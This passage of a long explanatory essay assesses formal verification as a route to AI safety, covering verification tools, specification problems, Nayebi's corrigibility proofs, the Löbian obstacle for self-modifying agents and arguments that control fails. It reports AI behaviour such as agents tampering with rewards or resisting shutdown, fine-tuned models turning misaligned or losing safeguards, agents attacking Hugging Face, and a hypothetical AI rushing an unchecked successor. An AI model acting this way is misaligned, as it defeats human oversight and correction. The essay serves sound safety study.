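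ARC's clearest success so far is with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks built from plain layers of connected units. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes its averages, correlations and some finer statistics, without running any input through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger when estimating the probability of rarer events. The paper also proves that, for wide enough networks and small enough errors, one version of the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width.

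But these networks were untrained, with random weights. The theorem also limits only the average error over all such networks, not the error for any particular one. Training adjusts weights to work together, which is where a presumption of independence is most likely to fail. ARC expects its methods to suit trained networks even better because they have more structure to exploit, but an algorithm has to find that structure first.

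In *returning to arc*, a post from 2026, ARC's executive director says he thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He thinks finding that explanation is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### What verification tools can handle

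Other researchers still require a sound proof and have tried to build faster tools. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published one called Reluplex and tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks designed to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden units, about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs. One property they checked was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

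The hidden units are of a type called ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. As in Agarwal's 32-unit network, each unit is either on or off, and the lowest output is easy to find for any one on-off pattern. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. A modern tool avoids most of them in the following way:

1. It calculates a range for every unit, as in the cheap method at the start of this section.
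2. If a unit's range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the tool knows whether the unit is on or off.
3. If the ranges are too wide to settle the property, the tool picks an undecided unit, or divides the range of an input, and treats the resulting cases separately.
4. It repeats this until it has settled every case, found an input that violates the property, or run out of time.

Checking the ACAS Xu properties originally took anything from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. An annual competition for verification tools now allows about two minutes for each property.

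*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. A correct answer added 10 points and a wrong one subtracted 150, which discouraged guessing. The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tools had to determine whether it would still classify a picture correctly after small changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty here, because very little of the input varies when only one pixel can change.

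The two vision transformers built for the contest were much smaller, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and only two or three layers. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. VNN-COMP (2026) scheduled the next contest for July 2026 in Lisbon.

In one set of problems in the 2025 contest, networks classify sentences, either to recognise when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot or to screen medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list. The tools try to prove that the small network gives the right answer for every point in a box around the known rewordings of a sentence. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

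GPT-3 has about 1,300 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and more than two million times as many as the larger vision transformer. A proof of alignment would also have to cover every conversation the model could have, whereas most of the image problems cover only inputs very close to one particular picture.

### Networks that have no short proof

Better tools can't remove the difficulty in every case. As Großmann notes, Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast general method for solving NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Networks are this hard to verify because they can encode other NP-complete problems. For example, one set of VNN-COMP problems turns a logical formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables into a network that produces a particular output for some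 input if and only if the formula has a solution.

This affects how long proofs must be as well as how long they take to find. A bad input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, since anyone can run the network on it and see the result. A proof that no bad input exists may have to be far longer. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) describes safety verification as coNP-complete, which is the technical name for this harder side of the problem. If every safe network had a short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be the same, and most researchers expect that they are not. So some safe networks probably have no such proof.

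The hardness result, like the undecidability results, is about a whole class of networks, so it doesn't establish whether a particular chatbot has a short proof. It therefore doesn't support Yao's much stronger claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

A stronger result is known for "unique-hard-attention" transformers, in which each attention step selects a single position. Großmann, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) showed that verifying simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete. Computer scientists have proved that no fast general method exists for problems this hard, so this result does not depend on an unproven belief about NP. It also follows that, for any fast proof checker, some true statements about these transformers have no short proof that the checker could accept.

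However, this theoretical model allows texts of any length. A deployed model has a limited context window, which also limits the length of any bad input, and running the model once on such an input confirms that the input is bad. Verification is then closer to the ReLU case, where short proofs probably don't always exist but may exist for the network a developer wants to use.

### Whether understanding will shorten the proofs

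Gross and colleagues provide the best evidence for Leike's hope that understanding a network would shorten the proof. A partial explanation of their networks made the proof four million times shorter, and it still guaranteed 95 per cent accuracy. But the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time, and none of the shorter proofs came close to showing that. The proof can't rule out a mistake on the remaining 5 per cent of inputs, which a proof of safety would also have to cover. If this gap between proven and actual accuracy remains in a network with 8,300 parameters and one simple task, it could be much worse in a language model.

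Barak suspects that the algorithms inside AI systems are messy, which would account for the difficulty of explaining the last few per cent. If a chatbot answers a billion questions a day, even an explanation that holds in 99.999 per cent of cases leaves 10,000 answers a day unexplained. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he concludes that reliability matters more than interpretability for safety and control. He points out that people already control companies and large programs without completely understanding them. He would still use interpretability to compare training methods, for example to see which of two leads to more deception.

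If he is right about how messy networks are, an exact account of a network might be nearly as long as the network itself. That would be a bigger obstacle to human understanding than to machine-checked proof, because a computer can easily read a file of that size.

A proof becomes impractical when it also has to account for how the parts of a network affect one another. GPT-3's parameters form about 1.5 × 10²² pairs, and at one byte per pair, a list of them would fill 15 billion one-terabyte drives. A short proof has to justify ignoring nearly all of these interactions at once. Gross and colleagues couldn't always find a way to do this, even for one layer.

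Developers may be able to make the task easier by changing how they train a network. Some training methods keep the calculated ranges narrow so that a tool can prove more about the finished network. Kaulen and colleagues include a set of problems that compares two such methods with ordinary training, on image classifiers with up to 1.1 million parameters.

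## Whether the theorem can state what people want

A short, correct proof about a large network would still be useless if it proved the wrong statement. Suppose a hospital has a proof that its AI scheduler never leaves a registered patient waiting more than four hours. The scheduler could satisfy this by delaying registration, leaving sick people to queue outside. The proof would still be correct, but the specification would not match what the hospital wanted. The proof might also assume that at most 200 patients arrive in a day. If a flu epidemic brings 300, some will wait longer than four hours because the world model was wrong.

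The first problem is that the specification can differ from what people want, and the second is that the world model can differ from the world.

### Values that don't settle on one target

Großmann argues that human values don't give a specification anything definite to match, so people first have to decide what an AI system should be aligned with. He illustrates this with a project to remove bias from a language model's word associations. The researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to judge which link was a stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning.

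People also disagree, and combining their preferences can fail even if everyone's are perfectly clear. Suppose three people rank privacy, safety and convenience:

1. Ann puts privacy first, then safety, then convenience.
2. Ben puts safety first, then convenience, then privacy.
3. Cara puts convenience first, then privacy, then safety.

Two of the three prefer privacy to safety, two prefer safety to convenience, and two prefer convenience to privacy. An AI that follows the majority therefore has no best option. Großmann cites more general results showing that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement.

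Even an agreed target can depend on facts nobody knows yet. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless at the time. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous.

What people want also changes, and AI systems can help change it, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, if millions of people use AI agents every day, they may come to accept agents that act without asking. A specification that refers to people's values today will become outdated, but if it refers to whatever people approve of at the time, a system could satisfy it by changing what they approve of.

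One answer is to specify a fair process for choosing principles instead of specifying the values themselves. Großmann thinks this is more plausible, but objects that somebody then has to define a fair process. That may still be easier, since people who disagree about taxes can agree on how to count votes, and a rule for counting votes is exact enough to prove things about. However, a proof that an AI followed the agreed process wouldn't show that the outcome was good.

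### Specifications learned from examples

Developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, on people's judgements of which answers are better, instead of writing values down by hand. We could use such a network as the specification and try to prove that a chatbot's answers always score above some threshold. In his sketch of a complete solution, Jan Leike worried that this specification would itself be a fallible network.

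A learned reward's mistakes matter more than their number suggests, because a system that searches for high scores also finds the mistakes. Suppose that one candidate answer in 10,000 is harmful but gets top marks by mistake. If a chatbot generates 100,000 candidates and picks the one with the highest score, about ten of the candidates will be harmful answers with top marks. Großmann cites an experiment in which training harder against a learned reward at first improved performance on a more trustworthy measure and then made it worse. A proof that every answer scores well would not protect against such mistakes.

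### How much people would have to communicate

An AI might instead find out what people want by exchanging messages with them. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) works out the minimum communication this requires. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of a task between 0 and 1, and each agent has its own beliefs about which states are likely. The agents exchange messages until their expected scores differ by at most ε on each objective, with probability above 1 − δ.

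These agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so real people and machines should find agreement harder. Even so, Nayebi claims that for some objectives any method must use a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

In the example behind this bound, each agent has a secret number and the score depends on the sum of all the numbers. An agent that receives too few bits about another's number can't estimate the sum closely enough. For two agents, Nayebi's formula gives a minimum of log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits per objective. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, that is about 5.6 bits. A person and an AI with 1,000 objectives would then need at least 5,600 bits, or about 700 characters of text.

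That is hardly a barrier, but the number of objectives could be far larger. Suppose 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, and the right behaviour follows no pattern across situations. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ situations then needs its own objective, and nobody could exchange enough bits to cover them all. Nayebi concludes that developers should aim for a small set of values. How serious the barrier is therefore depends on how far human values follow general patterns.

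The factor N² is less well supported than the factor M. Nayebi gets it by adding up the minimum for every pair of agents, but one agent could collect all the numbers and send everyone the total. For 100 agents and ε = 0.01, that takes about 3,300 bits per objective, while adding up all 4,950 pairs gives about 27,600. So his example doesn't establish that the number of bits must grow with the square of the number of agents.

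### Specifying that an AI accepts correction

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a small set of objectives that leaves out most human values. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it and switch it off. Under Nayebi's definition, taken from earlier work by Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, doesn't try to get the button pressed, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise does its job.

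He proves that no single reward of the usual kind secures all this in every environment he considers. In those environments, the agent can tamper with its reward and collect more than twice the normal maximum from then on, unless somebody switches it off.

His alternative scores five things separately: waiting for a person's decision, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In the simplest version, the assistant decides once whether to bypass the switch and act, shut itself down, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. Waiting scores +1, and the other two options score −1. Each score has a weight, and the weights must be far enough apart that the task score can't outweigh the safety scores.

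Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting instead of acting then gains 20 points. The terms for truth, irreversible effects and the task could favour acting by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points, and the term for the switch is already at its maximum when the assistant waits. So the best policy is always to wait.

The result is exact, but its terms have narrower meanings than they do in everyday use. "Truth" applies to messages in a finite formal language that describes the state of the game and what the assistant has observed, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's English. Whether the switch works depends on a simulation of what happens when someone presses it, so the proof needs a world model. An assistant that always waits also needs a person to judge every action, which would be hard to do for an agent that takes thousands of steps a day.

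In practice, developers would train networks to estimate the five scores. Nayebi proves that the probability of failure in one decision is then at most

C × (e₁ + 4e₂),

where e₁ measures how far the assistant falls short of the best policy, e₂ is the largest error in the learned total score, and C depends on the weights. With the weights above, and −0.5 for another constant in the proof, C is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 3.2 × 0.05, or 16 per cent. Moving the weights further apart lowers C, but errors in the scores may grow with the weights. A further difficulty is that e₂ must cover every possible course of events, so somebody would first have to prove a worst-case bound about a learned network. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps and to successors, using the average squared error of each score.

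He also proves that a corrigible assistant can do harm on average and that a beneficial one can resist shutdown. To guarantee that his assistant does no net harm on average, he assumes that the person stops it whenever the available information favours stopping, and that shutdown isn't harmful on average. A tired overseer who approves everything would violate the first assumption.

If an attacker can rewrite the agent in any way, no general procedure can decide whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. Nayebi shows that a procedure can still efficiently check whether the agent stays corrigible over a limited number of steps.

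### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is mainly about the gap between the world model and the world. It argues against Tegmark and Omohundro's plan and against guaranteed safe AI, the design by Dalrymple and colleagues. Ammann, one of that design's inventors, replies to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

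Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. Engineers verified the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain design errors, but not a broken transistor or a failed landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

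Ammann agrees that a guarantee is only ever about a model, but replies that the model can be conservative instead of exact. A model can correctly bound a temperature below 50 without predicting its value, just as the thermostat proof uses a limit on draughts without predicting them. Engineers can also add monitors and a backup system, as in the self-driving car, in case the model is wrong. This approach works well if engineers know which quantities to limit.

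Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he thinks, we would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describes the request as "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

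Ammann replies that a virus can't infect anyone unless it gets into a cell, so we could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that the full plan is too hard for current technology. Passing the check also wouldn't prove that the DNA is harmless because, as Dickson notes, someone could insert a sequence directly into a human cell by gene editing.

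In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro suggests a simpler approach, in which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and the synthesis machine is proven to make nothing else. Nobody would have to prove anything about the human body, but people's safety would depend on the board's judgement.

Dickson also doubts that we could measure the world well enough to start such a simulation. Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that exact predictions require complete measurements but limits often don't. Her answer is convincing for systems that damp small differences, as the thermostat does, but less so where small differences grow. She accepts this restriction and recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, but thinks it a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend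 on what individual people do.

Dickson and Ammann both expect AI to help find proofs, but they disagree about when it could help build the missing models. Dickson thinks major help with modelling and measurement will come only with superintelligence, when it would be too late. Ammann expects useful help much sooner. The Signal project is evidence only for the point about proofs, since AI agents wrote the proof but didn't have to model human beings.

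Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof, and can't inspect it at all if it's a distant server running a chatbot. He concludes that guarantees would need continual physical inspections. Ammann points out that developers could prove some properties to outsiders without revealing trade secrets, but somebody would still have to check that the hardware matches its description. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-detecting chips are meant to help with that check.

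In a comment on Dickson's essay, Agustín Martínez Suñé objects that guaranteed safe AI doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, since the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Dickson answers that even 1 per cent is far too high for a DNA machine that people are trying to misuse. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. A limit of one in a billion would be useful, but Dickson thinks that even a weak guarantee about such a machine would need a model almost as detailed as a strong guarantee would.

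These replies defend the method for narrow problems, but they don't show that it could make a general assistant safe. Hatfield-Dodds complains in another comment that supporters talk about well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and about advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. Ammann partly avoids this problem because she doesn't claim to solve alignment. She wants to use narrow guarantees to protect critical infrastructure, so people would still need some other way to make a chatbot safe.

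### Two specifications compared

The easiest way to see the difference between a narrow property and a broad one is to try to write both down. "This program never writes outside its memory" and "this program never helps cause a death" are about the same length in English.

| What we need | Never writes outside its memory | Never helps cause a death |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | A write instruction and a range of addresses | Death, help, cause, and what would have happened otherwise |
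| World model | How the processor carries out each instruction | What people do with the program's output, and everything else that affects whether they live |
| Period covered | Until the program stops | Years or decades after someone uses it |
| Measurements | Whether the chip and the running code match their descriptions | Who received the output, what they did with it, and why people died |

The first property can be stated in one line of mathematics: every write address is at least *a* and at most *b*. Chip makers publish what each instruction does, so most of the world model is available too.

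For the second property, consider a navigation app with a hundred million users. It sends a driver down a road where, a minute later, she hits a cyclist. If she had taken another route, the cyclist would have lived. On one common test of causation, the app helped cause the death, although it did nothing wrong. Any app used on this scale would fail the specification sooner or later. Counting only deaths that the app could have foreseen would be fairer, but then we have to define what it could have foreseen. We might instead require that the app doesn't increase the total number of deaths. But then we would have to estimate how many people would have died without it, and the requirement would allow the app to harm some people as long as it saved others.

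A conservative model doesn't solve this, because if it allows people to do anything with the program's output, any useful output might lead to a death and the verifier must reject it. The verifier can approve useful output only if the model excludes some human behaviour. One reader asked Ammann how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology, and nobody has yet produced one for open conversation.

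### What people can write down today

Engineers can already write exact specifications for many limits on what an AI system does inside a computer. They can require that it never reads certain files, never spends more than a fixed amount, never carries out an action before somebody approves it, and stops within a fixed number of steps after a shutdown signal. They can also restrict it to a list of approved actions or DNA sequences. These limits can support alignment, but none refers to the system's intentions or human values.

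Physical limits are harder, but possible where engineers have good models. A rule that a vehicle must stay at least two metres from every pedestrian is exact, but proving that the vehicle will follow it requires assumptions about sensors, brakes and how fast people move. Nayebi's conditions for corrigibility are exact within his game, but to apply them to a real assistant, developers would have to define what counts as bypassing the off switch when the assistant can send emails, write code and persuade people.

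Nobody has an adequate formal specification for honesty in ordinary English, harmless advice, persuasion without manipulation, or doing what a person meant. A learned reward model scores these things, but the model's mistakes carry over into any proof about its scores.

Proving the properties that people can specify would still have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A proven rule that no agent could connect to a computer outside an approved list would have blocked the attack, provided that the real network matched its description in the proof and Hugging Face wasn't on the list. That rule doesn't require a definition of misalignment.

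## Whether a guarantee survives when the system changes

Suppose OpenAI had proved in June 2026 that its agents could connect only to approved computers. After retraining the agents in August, it would have needed to know whether the proof still applied. AI systems can also change without retraining. An agent that saves notes and reads them later behaves differently as the notes pile up. A more capable agent could rewrite its own code or build a successor to take over its work.

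### A check that every new version must pass

The argument that kept the temperature controller within its limits also works for successive versions of a program, if a fixed checker decides which versions may run:

1. Version 1 meets the specification and cannot alter or bypass the checker.
2. The checker installs a new version only with a valid proof that it, too, meets the specification and cannot alter or bypass the checker.
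3. So if any version has both properties, the next one has them as well.

By induction, every version has both properties. Nobody has to predict what later versions will look like, even though they may be far more capable than version 1. The proof has to cover access to the checker because otherwise version 2 could behave perfectly and then install an unchecked version 3. Nayebi likewise requires a corrigible agent's successors to obey.

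The proof is easiest when the limit is enforced outside the part of the system that changes. For example, a developer can replace an AI agent each night without proving its spending limit again, as long as no update can alter the payment system that enforces the limit.

Small risks add up when developers rely on something weaker than proof. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* describes a hypothetical AI that has a 99 per cent chance of preserving its goals each time it alters itself. Its chance of getting through 1,000 alterations without a failure is about one in 23,000. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require a failure rate of about one in 100,000 for each alteration.

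These figures assume that each alteration fails or succeeds independently. A proof checker's mistakes would be correlated, because the same check serves every version. No version fails if the checker, the specification and the world model are all correct, but a gap in the specification may be shared by every version. It therefore makes sense to spend years getting the check right.

But developers may not want to wait for it. In a story in the same essay, an AI has a two-day method for aligning its successor. It runs a shorter test instead after discovering that rival AIs, which recklessly copy and modify themselves, will overtake it unless it releases the successor within two hours. One reader suggested preparing for weaker alignment, in which successive systems wouldn't accept unlimited correction but would still partly cooperate, including when one replaces another.

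### An agent that has to trust its successor

With a fixed checker, people choose the axioms, and the AI never has to judge whether the axioms are trustworthy. Some researchers have studied agents that must judge this themselves before they build a successor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it creates further agents like itself, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

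Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a serious obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that acts only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action serves its goal. Let the goal be safety. The agent is thinking of building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The successor will think of actions that its maker hasn't, so the maker can't check them one by one. It tries a general argument instead:

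1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The maker can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 looks harmless too, since the maker already relies on T for everything it does. But it has to prove line 2 from T itself, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. Löb's theorem covers any theory T that has a definite list of axioms and is strong enough for arithmetic, and any statement P:

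*If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.*

In other words, T can vouch for its own proofs of P only if it can already prove P. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Add "P is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory can now prove that T doesn't prove P.
3. If T doesn't prove P, adding "P is false" can't produce a contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
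4. By Gödel's result, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So "P is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

Suppose an agent that reasons in a formal system T wants to trust its successor's proofs in T about every action, including the release of a deadly virus. T would then have to prove "if T proves that releasing the virus is safe, then it is safe". But by Löb's theorem, if T proves that statement, it also proves that releasing the virus is safe. The same is true of every other action, so axioms that let an agent trust its successor in this way would also let it prove that every action is safe.

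The maker could still approve a successor that takes only actions the maker has already proved safe, but that would waste the successor's greater ability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) restates the 2013 paper's principle that a theory of trust has to allow for a successor whose actions its maker can't predict.

### Ways round Löb's theorem

The simplest remedy is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉, which can trust one that uses T₉₈. No theory has to prove that its own theorems are true, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. But each agent can prove less than the one that built it, and after a hundred generations the agent has only T and can't approve a successor at all.

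Another remedy, called parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ for an unspecified number. If an agent knows that its successor has proved something about κ, it may conclude the same thing about κ − 1. In the comments on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one reader suspected that the chain of successors would still end when κ ran out. The reply was that the agent never finds out what κ is, so it can always build another agent with the same axioms. However, it has to accept a slightly weaker form of each conclusion, which doesn't work for some goals. According to the same discussion, the agents known to tile are satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough, and meliorizers, which only look for improvements on a fallback plan.

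An endless sequence of theories, each proving that the next can be trusted, avoids the loss of strength. But an agent that reasons this way may put off its task forever, because every version can prove that a later version will do it.

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues use this to sketch theorems about agents that choose the action with the best expected result. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

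One assumption excludes situations in which the agent fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and chooses again. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the other choice is green with probability q, pressing green is worth an expected 10q dollars and pressing red 5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below one third. The agent would then do better to rewrite itself to always press green, so its original design would not last.

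The most realistic of these theorems has stricter assumptions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and may not cause further modifications. The agent also has to know how good its future choice will be before it knows what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They say that theorems of this kind are still far from giving much practical advice. Even a complete theorem would show only that an agent keeps its goals, which could be harmful ones, such as turning the world into paperclips.

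A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, prefers to assume a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. The fixed checker is an example. People outside the system decide to trust its axioms, so no version of the system has to justify them.

This doesn't entirely avoid the limit set by Löb's theorem. If a new version chooses its actions by searching for proofs in T, a checker that also uses T can't prove that all those actions will be safe. The checker can prove that the new version takes only actions that have passed the check. People then have to trust T themselves to conclude that those actions are safe. They also have to decide whether to accept stronger axioms, because the AI can't justify those from the old ones.

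### Whether self-modification defeats every verifier

In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. There are simple exceptions, such as a program that clips its result to between 0 and 1. The result stays in that range even if the code that runs before the clipping step is replaced every day.

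The preprint's argument excludes such cases by assumption. It treats self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its next version, and considers only rules that make at least one safe program unsafe. It then uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the rule will change that program from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe.

From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a program already certified as safe will still be safe after its next change. An example in the preprint contradicts that conclusion. It counts a program as safe if it answers every input, and the rule for changing the program deletes every answer except the one to input 0. The next version is therefore always unsafe, and predicting this takes no calculation. The undecidable question is whether the current program is safe. The conclusion does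 hold for some other rules, so no single algorithm can predict the result of every kind of self-modification.

The proof also assumes that the next version depends only on the current program's answers, not on how the program works inside. Training a neural network breaks this assumption. Two networks with different weights can give identical answers, and the same training can then change them in different ways.

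Gumbau Mezquita claims that an honest verifier can approve every version of a system that violates its specification the whole time. The claim applies to schemes the preprint calls "faithful", which check the system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and approve the system whenever all of that behaviour is correct. The set can grow from one version to the next. Suppose a tester has an endless list of questions and asks version 1 the first question, version 2 the first two, and so on. If version n answers the first n questions properly and all later ones harmfully, every version passes despite being dangerous.

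This proof is correct, but it is more about testing than change. Version 1 was already dangerous, so the system never had a guarantee to lose. A program that never changed could also pass a fixed set of questions and then misbehave. The proof also assumes that the verifier can't read the program. Anyone who read it could find the instruction to misbehave after question n, and a sound proof checker would reject the program because no valid proof of its safety exists.

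Proof checkers aren't "faithful" in the preprint's sense, because they can reject a program that has passed every test. Gumbau Mezquita dismisses such verifiers, arguing that they either approve nothing or reject a safe system. But a program that passes every test may still be unsafe, as the example of the growing question list shows, and a verifier can be sound even if it rejects some safe programs.

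The preprint also argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. This assumes that each supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and must also modify itself. But a proof checker doesn't need to be that capable, and it doesn't have to change.

According to the preprint, designers can escape its theorem about self-modification by permitting only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system then loses some of its ability to improve. They could also require a proof after each change and keep the system switched off until the checker has finished. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this stops an unchecked version from acting, but that nothing guarantees in general that the new certificate is correct. A sound checker does guarantee this if its axioms, the specification and the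 world model are right. It can't guarantee that every safe improvement has a proof that somebody can find, so a system with a fixed outside verifier may stop improving, but these theorems don't show that it would become unsafe.

### The argument that control fails in the long run

All of this concerns changes that a checker can inspect before they take effect. In *The Control Problem* (2023), Remmelt Ellen sets out an argument by Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, about changes that nobody would inspect. General AI here means machinery that learns and can maintain and produce its own parts without people. To control that machinery's effects on the world, a system has to detect and model them, predict where they lead, compare the result with some standard and correct any difference. Ellen argues that each step misses something and that the errors build up.

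Meanwhile, the parts keep changing, and those whose side effects help them last or multiply become more common, even if nobody intended those effects. Melting silicon dioxide to make chips takes more than 1,400 °C, and chips run best when they are very cold, but people have to stay close to room temperature. Ellen concludes that the machinery would gradually alter the planet toward the conditions that hardware needs. Correcting the harmful variants would leave the ones whose harm is hardest to detect. Landry estimates that this process would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years.

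Ellen claims that nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the probability that such AI eventually kills everyone, and that extinction becomes certain in the long run. The post includes no formal reasoning for either claim.

The first commenter praises the ecological perspective but considers the scenario Ellen describes plausible rather than logically necessary. The commenter suggests that machines could use the rest of the solar system, or that they and living things could come to depend on each other, and adds that the post hasn't really argued that a superintelligence couldn't keep human-friendly values. Ellen answers that the argument is about the unplanned effects of the robots' parts, not what the robots decide to do, and that the outcome depends on whether error correction can counteract selection for harmful effects.

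The post doesn't settle that question. Incomplete control can be sufficient, as it is for the temperature controller. Selection also needs variation, which a machine can limit by comparing copies of its code bit by bit and discarding any that differ, but this wouldn't limit a factory's effects on the air and water around it. To prove that extinction is certain, Ellen would have to show that selection overcomes every possible method of correction. Nobody has a world model that covers centuries of interaction between machines and living things, which would be needed to prove that the risk stays below some limit.

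### What further training does to real models

Developers of today's language models don't prove that a new round of training preserves good behaviour, and it often doesn't. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model had learned something from the apparent deceit.

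Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed its safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, but less.

People chose the training data in those experiments, whereas *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied models that train themselves and measured their safety before and after. Some models learned from examples they had generated, and others from tasks they had set themselves. All the models that trained on their own examples became less safe. Safety also kept falling over successive rounds of self-training.

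The induction over versions doesn't apply to these models, because nothing in the training process preserved safety from one version to the next. A rule that no version may score worse on safety tests than the last would have stopped these declines, since tests revealed them, but it wouldn't prevent a decline in anything the tests don't measure. The experiments don't show that training always erodes alignment. Developers can mix safety examples into each round to try to limit the erosion, although that gives no guarantee.

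### How soon a proof is out of date

Even one step of training usually changes most of a network's weights. A proof about the old weights then doesn't apply to the new ones, even if the new network is just as safe.

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that the top model on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. If a team could verify a language model in four weeks, the time Google DeepMind's agents needed for the Signal library, and started on the day the model took the lead, the proof would typically be ready about three weeks before another model overtook it. The proof would still be true of the older model, which many people might go on using, but anyone who wanted the most capable model would have to use one without a proof.

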